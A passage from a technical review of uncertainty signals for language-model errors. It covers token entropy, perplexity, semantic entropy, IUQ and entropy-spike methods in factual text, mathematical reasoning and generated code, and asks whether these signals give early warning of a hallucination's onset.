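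This may be why semantic entropy did no better than token entropy on long answers. It had a lower AUROC for both Llama models on HealthBench and for the 8B model on LongFact. For the 70B model on LongFact, the two AUROCs were the same, but at a 10% false-positive rate semantic entropy had a recall of 39%, compared with 30% for token entropy. That would be useful in a warning system that must keep false alarms low. However, on the extended LongFact prompts, recall was 29% for semantic entropy and 37% for token entropy.

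The method also requires a lot of computation. Ten continuations form 45 pairs, each of which needs a judgement in both directions. An answer with 50 entities would require 500 continuations and 2,250 pairs. Ten samples also provide only a coarse estimate, so semantic entropy is often zero whether the model gives one meaning a probability of 95% or 99.9%.

Even for short answers, sampling may not be worth the extra computation. Across three models and two sets of questions, Gabriel and Wang found an average AUROC of 0.82 for first-token entropy and 0.79 for agreement in meaning among sampled answers. Measuring first-token entropy requires generating one answer instead of eleven, and combining it with the sampled agreement raised the AUROC by only 0.02 on average. They warn that this may not carry over to long text, where a statement often has no clear first token that determines which fact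 the model states.

### Questioning each claim separately

If much of the misleading uncertainty comes from how freely a long text can be written, a system could turn each claim into a short question. Interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ) does this after the answer is complete.

In IUQ, the model writes five answers to the same prompt and divides each into claims. It writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question three times in a separate session. It then estimates how much these replies contradict the claim and those before it. IUQ combines this estimate with the share of the five original answers that support the claim. An early contradiction also counts against later claims, but its effect fades as the text goes on.

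In an example from Fan and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B described Rory Byrne, an engineer and racing-car designer, as an Irish architect and invented a firm, buildings and awards to match. All 11 claims in that answer were false. Three of the five answers supported the claim that he was an architect, because they contained similar invented details. But when the model had to name his profession without the biography, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

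Those answers were also wrong, but they disagreed with each other, which revealed uncertainty that was not apparent in the biography. Once the model has written "architect", a made-up architecture prize fits the context, so the token probabilities may show little sign of the original mistake.

The table gives average AUROCs for the five models whose token probabilities were available.

| Signal | Biographies | LongFact |
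|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy in the claim | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity of the claim | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Entropy of the separate short answers | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Share of the five answers that support the claim | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| IUQ | 0.89 | 0.74 |

With GPT-4o included, IUQ's averages are 0.86 and 0.74. Most of its advantage over token entropy comes from comparing several full answers. The questions and the fading penalty add only about 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on LongFact.

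The fourth row is the most relevant to token signals. Fan and colleagues found entropy more informative when they measured it on short answers to separate questions than in the original text, which supports the view that the surrounding text obscures uncertainty about facts. This did not hold for every model, however. For Llama 3.3 on biographies, the AUROC was 0.67 in the original text and 0.63 on the short answers.

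IUQ checks finished text, so it doesn't provide a live warning. Writing the five answers took about 1,300 tokens per topic, and checking them took about 252,000. As printed, the formula multiplies a claim's support by a measure of contradiction, so a claim with less support would receive a lower uncertainty score, the opposite of the intended result. The released code is therefore also worth consulting when reproducing the method.

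### Perplexity of a whole answer

Of these scores, perplexity over a whole answer takes the least compute and is the least suited to finding a false fact. One wrong year with a surprisal of 6 bits might raise the perplexity of a 500-token answer only from 1.87 to 1.88. A slightly unusual style could easily have a larger effect.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging can hide an error almost completely when a model copies a string of zeros and ones. They assume a common type of transformer that always picks its most likely token. If the model can copy one endless pattern with certainty at every length, there must also be long strings that it copies wrongly, even though the average surprisal of the correct copy approaches zero. For instance, a model that copies a long run of zeros correctly may fail on the same run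 with a 1 at the end, because one badly predicted digit barely changes the average. Experiments with a small transformer and with Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, with noisier results for Gemma. The proof concerns using perplexity to choose between models, and it measures the surprisal of the right answer rather than of the model's own mistake, but the averaging problem is the same in both cases.

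Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity with factual accuracy in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained versions of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy, which adds noise to training to limit the influence of any single document. Each version then wrote short articles on given topics, and a second model checked their claims against the real articles.

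The private versions often wrote text with lower perplexity, but it was less accurate. On science topics, 53.6% of the claims by one private version were supported, compared with 56.1% for the ordinary version. Among individual texts, many with low perplexity had few supported claims, and some with high perplexity had many. Ramesh and colleagues plot these results but don't report a correlation, so a weak relationship is still possible. The texts were only about 80 words long on average, so averaging perplexity over thousands of tokens can't fully explain the mismatch between perplexity and accuracy.

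A model's average entropy can be just as misleading. Private training raised entropy by spreading the next-token probabilities more widely, both on new topics and on articles that GPT-J had probably seen in its original training. Accuracy fell on the new topics but hardly changed on the familiar articles, where 30.4% of claims were supported without privacy and 29.5% and 30.6% were supported at two levels of privacy. The tokens that the private and ordinary versions rated as likely were also more similar on the familiar articles than on the new topics, so much of the extra entropy on the familiar articles may have come from a wider spread over the same candidates rather than a loss of knowledge.

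## Errors in step-by-step reasoning

Language models usually write out their working before answering a mathematics problem. A program can check the answer, so researchers can test uncertainty signals on thousands of solutions without reading them. But the check gives only one label for the whole response. A solution with a wrong answer may contain nine sound steps and one sign error, and a solution with the right answer may contain a mistake that a later step undid.

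High entropy is also often harmless in reasoning. To solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a model can factor, use the quadratic formula or complete the square. If it is equally likely to start with each method, the entropy is 1.58 bits, yet all three lead to the correct roots, 2 and 3. If the model then gives one root as −2, the error is the minus sign, which may have had a high probability. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also warns that high entropy can come from harmless alternatives. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning worked as well or better when it used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This suggests that many of the choices that matter for reasoning occur at high-entropy tokens.

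In the MATH results of Obeso and colleagues, the highest token entropy in a solution had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.69 for two Llama models. Several studies from 2026 examine whether the way entropy changes over a solution is more informative than its maximum or average.

### Counting jumps in entropy

In *EDIS*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that entropy is less stable in incorrect solutions. Their simplest test counts a spike wherever entropy changes by more than 0.7 from one token to the next. If their entropies are in nats, this threshold is slightly more than the change from certainty to an even choice between two tokens. Rises and falls both count, so one very uncertain token between two confident ones adds two spikes.

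| Model | Spikes in correct solutions (mean ± SD) | Spikes in incorrect solutions (mean ± SD) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49.3 ± 23.2 | 82.0 ± 39.3 | 1.66 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.9 ± 52.8 | 133.8 ± 145.6 | 3.62 |

These are totals per solution, with no adjustment for length. If the 4B model's incorrect solutions were 3.6 times as long as its correct ones, length alone could explain the difference.

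The Entropy Dynamics Instability Score (EDIS) has the same weakness. It combines two counts with the variance of the entropy:

EDIS = ½ · (burst count + rebound count) · (1 + variance of entropy)

The burst count is the number of positions where entropy is well above its value a fixed number of tokens earlier. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a steady rise, but the formula compares only the two ends of the window, so a single uncertain token can qualify. The rebound count is the number of positions where entropy is well above its lowest value so far. That lowest value soon falls close to zero, after which nearly every uncertain token counts, so longer solutions tend to have higher counts. If 5% of the tokens are uncertain in both a 300-token solution and a 900-token one, the rebound counts would be about 15 and 45, although the average entropy could be the same.

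In 26,356 solutions by the 1.5B model, EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804 for distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions, compared with 0.673 for average entropy. Some of that advantage may come from response length. When Zhu and colleagues used EDIS to choose and weight training examples, the trained models wrote responses of 453–525 tokens, compared with 620–646 after ordinary training. We would expect this if shorter responses tend to get lower EDIS scores.

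Question difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because EDIS also helped to choose among answers to the same question. With 16 answers per question, a vote weighted by EDIS was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% when weighted by average entropy and 46.2% for a simple majority. Some of the errors that EDIS weighting avoids may be garbled text rather than faulty reasoning. Zhu and colleagues' example of an incorrect solution contains Thai characters and a word fragment, and the spikes cluster around them.

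A fairer comparison would use the same number of tokens from every solution. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, come close to this by computing entropy and four related signals over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of each solution. They train a classifier on the mean and maximum of each signal to predict whether the final answer is wrong. As long as every solution is longer than the limit, length can't affect the result.

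Thoria and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and dataset, including recent Qwen and Gemma models. In some, an early portion of the solution predicted failure better than the whole solution, which they interpreted as the model settling on a wrong approach. In others, prediction kept improving to the end. The patterns they expected held in 20 of the 23 combinations. Picking the best of six lengths for the early portion favours it somewhat, because the highest of six noisy results is probably high partly by chance. To control for length in the whole solution, they removed everything after the final answer, but the reasoning itself still varies in length.

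### Do correct solutions settle down?

Jiang, Wang and colleagues report that correct solutions show a sustained fall in entropy. They plotted a running average of token entropy for solutions to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. In one example, entropy fell after initial exploration in a correct solution but stayed high in an incorrect solution to the same problem. Averages over 16 random samples of solutions showed the same pattern. The researchers stretched the curves to a common length so that solutions of different lengths could be compared.

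However, the averages pool solutions to different problems, and the correct solutions probably come mostly from the easier problems. The curves may therefore show only that models settle sooner on easy problems, not that failing to settle indicates a mistake. The evidence consists of plots, with no AUROC to compare with that of EDIS.

The paper also says that correct solutions have more frequent and larger drops from one token to the next. This appears to contradict the finding that correct solutions have fewer spikes, because drops and rises nearly cancel over a long text:

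total of all drops − total of all rises = first entropy − last entropy

The right-hand side is at most a few bits, while the totals on the left add up changes over hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a solution with a larger total drop must also have a total rise that is larger by almost as much. In a check on grade-school problems, Jiang, Wang and colleagues found a ratio of rises to drops of about 1.0. The running average can decline gradually while spikes become fewer, so the plots conflict less with EDIS than the claim about individual tokens does. The two papers also studied different kinds of model, and the long reasoning in *ERR+* may behave differently.

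During training, the method rewards entropy drops only when the final answer is correct. Jiang, Wang and colleagues state that a drop does not show that the step where it occurs is right.

### Entropy over sampled answers

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, measured entropy over a model's final answers rather than over its next token. After each step of a solution, the model writes five separate continuations, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The entropy of those five answers is 0 if they all agree, 0.67 nats if they split three to two, and 1.61 nats if they all differ.

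Zhao calls a solution monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. A solution would qualify if its five answers split 2–2–1 at the first step, split 3–2 at the second, and all matched at the third. Five matching wrong answers at every step would also qualify, because the entropy would stay at zero. In a pilot with 300 grade-school problems, 69 of the 221 monotone solutions were wrong.

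In the pilot, monotone solutions were right 68.8% of the time and the others 46.8%. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). Zhao concluded that the shape of the curve matters, not the size of the drop. However, across all possible cut-offs, preferring shorter solutions reduced errors about as well as preferring monotone ones.

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the study after registering the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Cochran tested four open models on the complete GSM8K (1,319 grade-school problems) and MATH-500 (500 competition-level problems) test sets. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B, was the one Zhao had used. R1-Distill is a reasoning-distilled model, trained on the output of a larger reasoning model.

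| Model and test set | Accuracy | Monotone solutions | Accuracy gap (points) | Correlation of total drop with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 84.6% | 56.3% | +9.6 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 50.5% | 14.6% | +27.5 | +0.41 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 46.6% | 69.3% | +20.7 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 8.5% | 30.2% | +7.5 | +0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 79.3% | 51.1% | +21.9 | +0.13 |
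| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 30.9% | 15.7% | +21.9 | +0.37 |
| R1-Distill-7B, GSM8K | 34.0% | 1.3% | +48.9 | +0.46 |
| R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500 | 23.4% | 0.6% | +10.0 | +0.38 |

The accuracy gap between monotone and other solutions appeared again, and for Qwen it was close to the 11.5 and 33.3 points Zhao had found on the same complete test sets. The claim that the size of the drop is uninformative held for Qwen on GSM8K, the setting closest to the original measurement, but not on MATH-500.

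For the reasoning-distilled model, only 17 GSM8K solutions and three MATH-500 solutions were monotone, too few for a useful estimate of the gap. Its solutions have many steps, which gives entropy more chances to rise. Cochran also limited solutions to 600 tokens, which cut off many of this model's solutions before they reached an answer and helps to explain its low accuracy. The number of rises was more useful than the yes-or-no flag. It predicted correctness for every model on both test sets, and Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.8% for solutions with no rises to 47.1% for those with three or more.

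A simpler measure, the entropy of the five answers after the last step, did better still. Its AUROC was higher than the monotone flag's in all eight combinations, and higher than that of the number of rises in seven. The flag is at a disadvantage here because, unlike the number of rises, it can't rank solutions within either group. The total drop, which is the first entropy minus the last, predicted correctness on MATH-500 because the last entropy is informative.

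Part of that advantage comes from how Cochran judged each solution, which was by the majority answer among the same five samples used to calculate the final entropy. In a smaller run on MATH-500 problems, judging each solution by its own answer instead lowered the AUROC of the final entropy from 0.772 to 0.698. This was still higher than the AUROC of the number of rises (0.660) or the flag (0.541). Where sampling is practical, taking five samples at the end may therefore be more useful than tracking the entropy of sampled answers throughout the solution.

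These results provide little information about token entropy. Thoria and colleagues found the size of token-level signals more predictive than their shape, and Zhao concluded the opposite, but the two studies measured different things.

### Bugs in generated code

Code can also be checked automatically by running it against tests. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models write solutions to 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, using greedy decoding. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models for predicting whether a whole program is correct.

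| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the program | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Average token entropy | 0.58–0.78 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.53–0.69 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

The highest entropy was the best of the token-based scores in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) suggests this is because a few decisive tokens can make a program fail, and averaging hides them. It proposes averaging only the K highest entropies, so that a single harmless spike doesn't determine the score. As with long error spans, though, a maximum tends to be higher in longer programs.

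With the two larger Gemini models, perplexity and average entropy detected errors in SQL about as well as guessing. Bouchard and colleagues suggest this is because SQL's rigid syntax makes most tokens easy to predict whether or not the query is right.

Functional entropy adapts semantic entropy to code. The model writes ten more programs, a second model groups together the programs it judges to have the same outputs, and the score is the entropy over the groups. Ordinary semantic entropy performed close to chance in nearly every case, because its language-inference model put almost all the programs in one group.

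### From a wrong answer to the wrong step

A signal can predict wrong answers without indicating where the mistake is. Suppose a model gets every easy problem right and every hard one wrong. Its solutions average 0.4 bits of entropy on easy problems and 0.7 bits on hard ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits in each group. Entropy then predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86. But if entropy is just as high at the sound steps of a hard problem as at the faulty one, its AUROC for finding the faulty step is 0.5.

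Labels on final answers can't replace labels on steps either. If one step in ten is wrong in each failed solution, marking all ten as wrong makes 90% of those labels false. By the earlier formula for mislabelled data, even a perfect step detector would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.55. Zhao tested whether token probabilities become less reliable at later steps, but had no step labels and so measured accuracy by the final answer. The average gap between confidence and this accuracy rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The most informative portion in the tests by Thoria and colleagues also doesn't locate errors, because it is a single length chosen for a whole set of solutions.

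Generated code offers a more direct test, because a repair shows which parts had to change. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) collected programs written by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. When a program failed its tests, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. The researchers compared the program with the smallest repair that passed, or with a reference solution if neither model succeeded, and marked the tokens that differed as wrong. In one program, the only change was to the comparison operator ">=".

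| AUROC | GPT-4o, lines | GPT-4o, tokens | Qwen, lines | Qwen, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (lowest in the line) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Agreement with five new programs | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Model's stated confidence in each line | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Probe on a 7B model | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Token probability was the weakest signal in every column. The probes did much better, but they had been trained on programs from the same four collections. When Gros and Devanbu left a collection out of training, the 7B probe's AUROC for GPT-4o's lines in that collection was only 0.55 to 0.65.

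Two studies tested the lowest token probability on GPT-4o's solutions to LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 Python problems. Its AUROC was 0.71 for identifying failed programs in Bouchard and colleagues' study and 0.59 for identifying faulty lines in Gros and Devanbu's. The comparison is rough because the programs were not the same, and Gros and Devanbu discarded failures that they could not repair.

Even 0.59 may overstate how well the signal locates a bug. The comparison includes lines from correct programs, so a signal that is higher throughout failed programs would score above 0.5 even if it could not locate the bug within them. Labels that cover too many tokens could instead understate it. The repairs that the models found for GPT-4o's programs changed 39% of the tokens on average, probably including some that were not at fault. On the simpler problems in HumanEval+, where those repairs changed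 only 16% of the tokens, the AUROC for lines was 0.70 for GPT-4o but still 0.54 for Qwen.

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) tests whether a score can find the first wrong step in mathematical and logical reasoning. It uses 300 flawed responses from each of two benchmarks, so the score must locate an error rather than predict whether one exists. Token entropy and surprisal, pooled by mean or maximum within each step, located the error less well than scores based on small disturbances to the model. The disturbance-based scores measure how sensitive a prediction is to these changes, which can reveal uncertainty that the original probabilities don't show.

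Local entropy is still related to errors. Jiang, Dong and colleagues had a language model mark the errors in reasoning by Qwen3-8B, then measured entropy and its variance in 15-token windows around them. Errors that did not follow from an earlier one were most frequent where entropy and variance were both high. Where only entropy was high, errors in general were more frequent. A detector could therefore look for high entropy and high variance together, but it would have to ignore places where the model was choosing between two sound methods.

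## Whether the signal comes before, at or after the error

A signal can help prevent an error only if it rises before the first wrong token. To find out when it rises, researchers label the first wrong token of each error position 0, take perhaps 20 tokens on either side, and average the entropy at each position over hundreds of errors. A rise at position −5 would come five tokens before the error, while a peak at 0 would coincide with it.

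Several mistakes can make a signal seem to come before an error. If a program records each distribution at the position of the token before the one it predicts, the spike appears one token early. Smoothing can make it appear even earlier. With an 11-token average centred on each position, a spike at position 0 starts to show at −5. Detectors that read the finished text in both directions can also seem to give early warning, because their input already includes the error. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin's forward-reading detector gave an average hallucination probability of 0.42 before the hallucination began, while a two-directional version gave 0.50.

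### A spike at the first wrong token

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied 6,857 hallucinated spans in RAGTruth answers by four open models (Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2). They ran the answers back through the models to recover the probabilities. In all four models, entropy and perplexity distinguished the first token of a span from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens in the span the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. When they calculated AUROC within each response, the pattern was the same on average, but the result for the first token varied greatly between responses.

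Part of that 0.8 may come from where errors tend to begin. A false span often opens with a name, a number or a new phrase, where entropy is high whether or not the content is true, and the comparison group includes every kind of correct token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the first tokens of right answers with the first tokens of wrong ones. When Llama 3.1 8B answered TriviaQA questions, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer. Entropy at that token alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second or third token did much worse. Because the tokens compared were in the same position, at least some of the signal is related to whether the answer is correct.

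Across the 1,136 spans Itkin aligned, entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the onset. The rise occurs within a single text, so differences in style between models, which inflated Itkin's comparison of separate answers, can't explain it. But the entropies came from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that wrote none of the answers. The rise therefore shows that the next word was hard for an outside model to predict, which is weaker evidence about the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer.

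*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the generating model's own entropy, including at the tokens before the error. Four Qwen3 models answered long factual prompts, and Claude, using web search, marked the claims it could not support. The table shows entropy in nats around the first unsupported claim in an answer. The half-life is the time the spike takes to lose half its height.

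| Model | Five tokens before | First token of the claim | Level afterwards | Half-life (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.01 | 2.68 | 1.46 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.47 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |

Entropy more than doubles at the onset of the error and falls most of the way back by the next token. It shows no sign of rising beforehand, since average entropy over the five preceding tokens is lower than in the text that follows, though that average could hide a small rise at the last of the five.

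The onset here is the first token of the claim, which may come well before the wrong detail. The spike is also measured against neighbouring tokens rather than the first tokens of supported claims, so some of it may be the ordinary uncertainty of starting a new statement.

### How a wrong token makes the next ones predictable

Suppose a model has no information about the birthplace of Elena Marsh, an invented architect from Cardiff, and writes "Elena Marsh was born in Leeds, West Yorkshire". The numbers below are also invented.

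| Token | Token probability | Entropy (bits) | Part of the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.50 | 2.0 | no |
| in | 0.60 | 1.3 | no |
| Leeds | 0.15 | 3.5 | yes, onset |
| , | 0.80 | 1.0 | yes |
| West | 0.70 | 1.3 | yes |
| Yorkshire | 0.99 | 0.1 | yes |

Entropy is high at "Leeds" because the model is guessing among British cities. "West Yorkshire" is just as false about Marsh, but it is easy to predict after "Leeds". The probabilities depend on the text so far, which now places her birth in Leeds, and Leeds is in West Yorkshire.

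Entropy at the tokens before "Leeds" doesn't signal the error either. The 2.0 bits at "born" come from the choice between her birth, her training and her buildings, and the 1.3 bits at "in" from the choice between a place and a date. Entropy covers only the next token, so the model's uncertainty about the city can't show up until the next token is a city. Even then the spike doesn't prove an error, because the entropy would have been the same 3.5 bits if sampling had picked "Cardiff".

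Models also build on mistakes they could recognise. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly, and the models then justified their wrong answers with further false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when a model commits to an early error and then makes others it would otherwise have avoided.

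Chakrabarti measured how often one unsupported claim follows another. In Qwen3-8B answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims after an unsupported one were also unsupported, compared with 29% after a supported one, a ratio of 1.71. The ratio was lower for smaller models, falling to 1.08 for the 0.6B model. Leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong removes the easiest and hardest topics, but obscure facts may still cluster within an answer, so the earlier error may not have caused all of the increase.

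An intervention by Chakrabarti gives some causal evidence. At steps where the writer and a larger model disagreed strongly, it lowered the probability of the tokens on which their disagreement was most unusual, while keeping the average disagreement fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. Since the larger model determined which tokens lost probability, some of this reduction may come from its knowledge rather than from breaking a chain of errors.

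Unsupported claims that continue a run of errors are more common than those that start one, and harder for a warning system to detect. Across the four models, 2,858 unsupported claims started a run and 10,900 continued one. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the claims that continued a run. Comparing the writing model with a larger model helps only a little. The divergence between the two models' distributions also peaked at the onset, but it took about three tokens to fall by half, compared with less than one for the writing model's entropy.

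### What averaging does to a spike

The four tokens of "Leeds, West Yorkshire" have an average entropy of 1.48 bits, lower than the 1.65 bits of the two correct tokens before them. Their perplexity is only slightly higher, at 1.86 compared with 1.83. A detector that averages over the error span would miss this error, although the third token in the table had by far the highest entropy.

The loss can be worked out for the general case. Under the normal formula from earlier, an AUROC of 0.80 at the first token means that wrong first tokens score 1.19 standard deviations higher than correct tokens. If the later tokens carry no signal and vary independently, averaging over n tokens divides the gap by n but the standard deviation only by √n:

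AUROC of the average = Φ(0.84 / √n)

| Tokens in the span | AUROC of the average entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.57 |

Taking the maximum would preserve the spike, though it would also pick up harmless ones.

A small average gap is therefore compatible with a sharp spike. In Qwen3-8B, entropy was 0.82 nats above its earlier level at the onset and 0.06 nats above it afterwards. Over a 20-token passage, that averages to 0.10 nats (0.14 bits), and the first token alone accounts for about 42% of the average. Li and colleagues found the same average gap in the contradictory passages of their larger model's stories, but the match is a coincidence, since the models and texts differ.

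Pooling all wrong tokens into one AUROC similarly hides the signal at the onset, because the pooled value is the average of the AUROCs at each position, weighted by token count. RAGTruth spans average 9.4 tokens, so onsets make up about 11% of the wrong tokens. If entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 at onsets and 0.52 elsewhere, the pooled AUROC would be 0.55. TinyLlama's entropy had a pooled AUROC of 0.551 in Itkin's tests, though the score is probably low partly because TinyLlama didn't generate the text.

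### Onsets in reasoning and in descriptions of images

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the same spike in a 1.5B reasoning model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. They split each solution at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment was valid, and people checked its judgments. Average entropy rose sharply in the segment where a valid solution first went wrong. It was also higher in invalid segments generally, including those after the first error.

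This signal seems to persist, unlike the one in factual text. The labels may explain the difference. The judge assessed each segment given the preceding ones and marked it invalid if it introduced an error, so a segment that correctly followed from an earlier mistake could count as valid. Later invalid segments would then be new errors, each with its own onset. Of the failed solutions, 43.5% had only one invalid segment, even though these solutions were much longer than correct ones.

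Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also found over 85% of the onsets in the first 30% of the solution. This is partly because position is measured as a share of the solution's length, which an error can increase. If an error in segment 10 causes the model to write 100 segments instead of 20, the error moves from the halfway point to the first tenth without happening any sooner.

The entropies are averaged over segments, so they don't show the order of events within a segment. If the thirtieth token of a step is a wrong sign, an entropy peak at the first token could warn a program 29 tokens ahead, but a peak at the sign itself would give the same average. The order matters because Zhu, Zhang and colleagues built a system that checks entropy at the first token of each step and tries other continuations when it is high.

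Jiang, Dong and colleagues call high entropy combined with high variance a "precursor" of new reasoning errors. But their 15-token window ends with the current token, so a single spike at the error would produce the supposed precursor. For example, if 14 tokens have an entropy of 0.2 and the wrong one has 3.0, the window's mean rises from 0.20 to 0.39 and its variance from 0 to 0.49. Thoria and colleagues define a "commitment point" in each set of solutions, after which they regard further uncertainty as noise. They locate this point by how well the signals predict a wrong final answer, and they have no marked errors to compare it with.

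*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* reports token-level results for models that reason about images. In 763 answers with hallucinations, entropy rose by an average of 0.245 at the first hallucinated token and dropped sharply at the next. Differences before the first hallucinated token were much smaller. The average change at a random position in 465 correct answers was 0.012. The 20-to-1 ratio between these averages exaggerates the effect, because rises and falls nearly cancel at random positions and almost any real jump would be many times larger than the average there. The first tokens of correct descriptions would have been a fairer control.

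The same study shows why a spike detector and an average can give different results. The longest run of low entropy lasted 21.4 tokens in hallucinated answers and 17.6 in correct ones, and correct answers had higher entropy on average throughout. An alarm based on high average entropy would therefore have flagged the correct answers. Longer answers tend to have longer runs, so answer length may account for some of the difference in run length.

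### How late an alarm comes

A spike in an average over a thousand errors doesn't mean that a detector can react to each one. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured the delay directly, using detectors that combined text features, a check against the source document and TinyLlama's probabilities. Each detector's threshold allowed one false alarm per 100 correct tokens. For the features in that study, theory gives a lower limit on the average delay:

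minimum delay ≈ ln(tokens between false alarms) / evidence per token = ln(100) / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens

The evidence per token, 3.5 nats, measures how much the features differ between hallucinated and correct text. The fastest detectors were far from this limit. They caught only 24% to 30% of errors and took 11 to 13 tokens to react to those. The average RAGTruth span is shorter than that delay, so the false phrase would often be complete before the alarm. When every miss was counted as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm budget was also loose, allowing roughly one false alarm per correct answer of about 120 tokens.

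The writing model's own entropy could react sooner, but the trade-off between recall and false alarms is just as hard. With an AUROC of 0.80 at the first token, the normal formula gives a recall of 13% if 1% of correct tokens raise an alarm. Activations seem to allow a better balance, but no earlier warning. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a monitor that crossed its threshold within about 1.2 tokens of a factual error, with a precision of 72% and a recall of 68% for hallucinated entities. Stopping the model avoided an average of 18 further tokens, which contained the error but did not prevent it.

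### Testing for real lead time

These results support the second and third meanings of early warning: a signal at the wrong token, and a flag that reaches the reader in time because the system holds the text back. They don't establish the first, a signal before the error, and some of the studies couldn't have found one. Snel and Oh left for later work the question of whether tokens outside the error spans have predictive value. Itkin assumes that text before the onset looks like correct text and counts an alarm there as a failure.

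Other signals can come before the error. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains probes to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model has written any of it. This estimate covers the whole answer, so in a long biography it would not identify the birthplace as the likely error. Sampling could be more specific. If a program generated ten continuations from "Elena Marsh was born", most would name a city, and disagreement among them would show that the model was about to guess.

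To test whether token entropy gives early warning, a researcher would first mark the exact token at which the text becomes false, such as a wrong name, without seeing the entropies. The researcher would match each error with a correct name from the same document as a control, then score each pair using only the tokens up to 1, 5, 10 or 20 tokens before each name. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 at the five-token cut-off would mean that the signal appears at least five tokens before the error. The probabilities that Snel and Oh recovered for RAGTruth would be a good starting point.

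A test for early warning has to exclude errors that closely follow other errors, because the spike at one false claim would look like a warning of the next. The clustering that Chakrabarti found makes such pairs common. The test also has to compare how often alarms precede errors with how often they would do so by chance. If each correct token has an independent 2% chance of triggering an alarm, about a third of all 20-token stretches will contain at least one, so finding an alarm in the 20 tokens before a third of the errors would not be evidence of early warning.

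The last step would be to return to the flagged token, generate a new continuation and count the errors that disappear. The program would do the same from unflagged tokens at the same distance from an error, because a second attempt often succeeds anyway. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues restarted failed solutions from the last valid segment, and more than 20% of them reached the right answer at least once. Restarts from flagged tokens would have to remove more errors than restarts from unflagged ones to justify the false alarms.

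## Confident errors and differences between models

The spike at the first wrong token appears in an average over many errors. Some of those errors have no spike because the model assigned nearly all the probability to the wrong token. How often this happens depends on the model's training, so a detector that works for one model can fail for another.

### Three causes of confident errors

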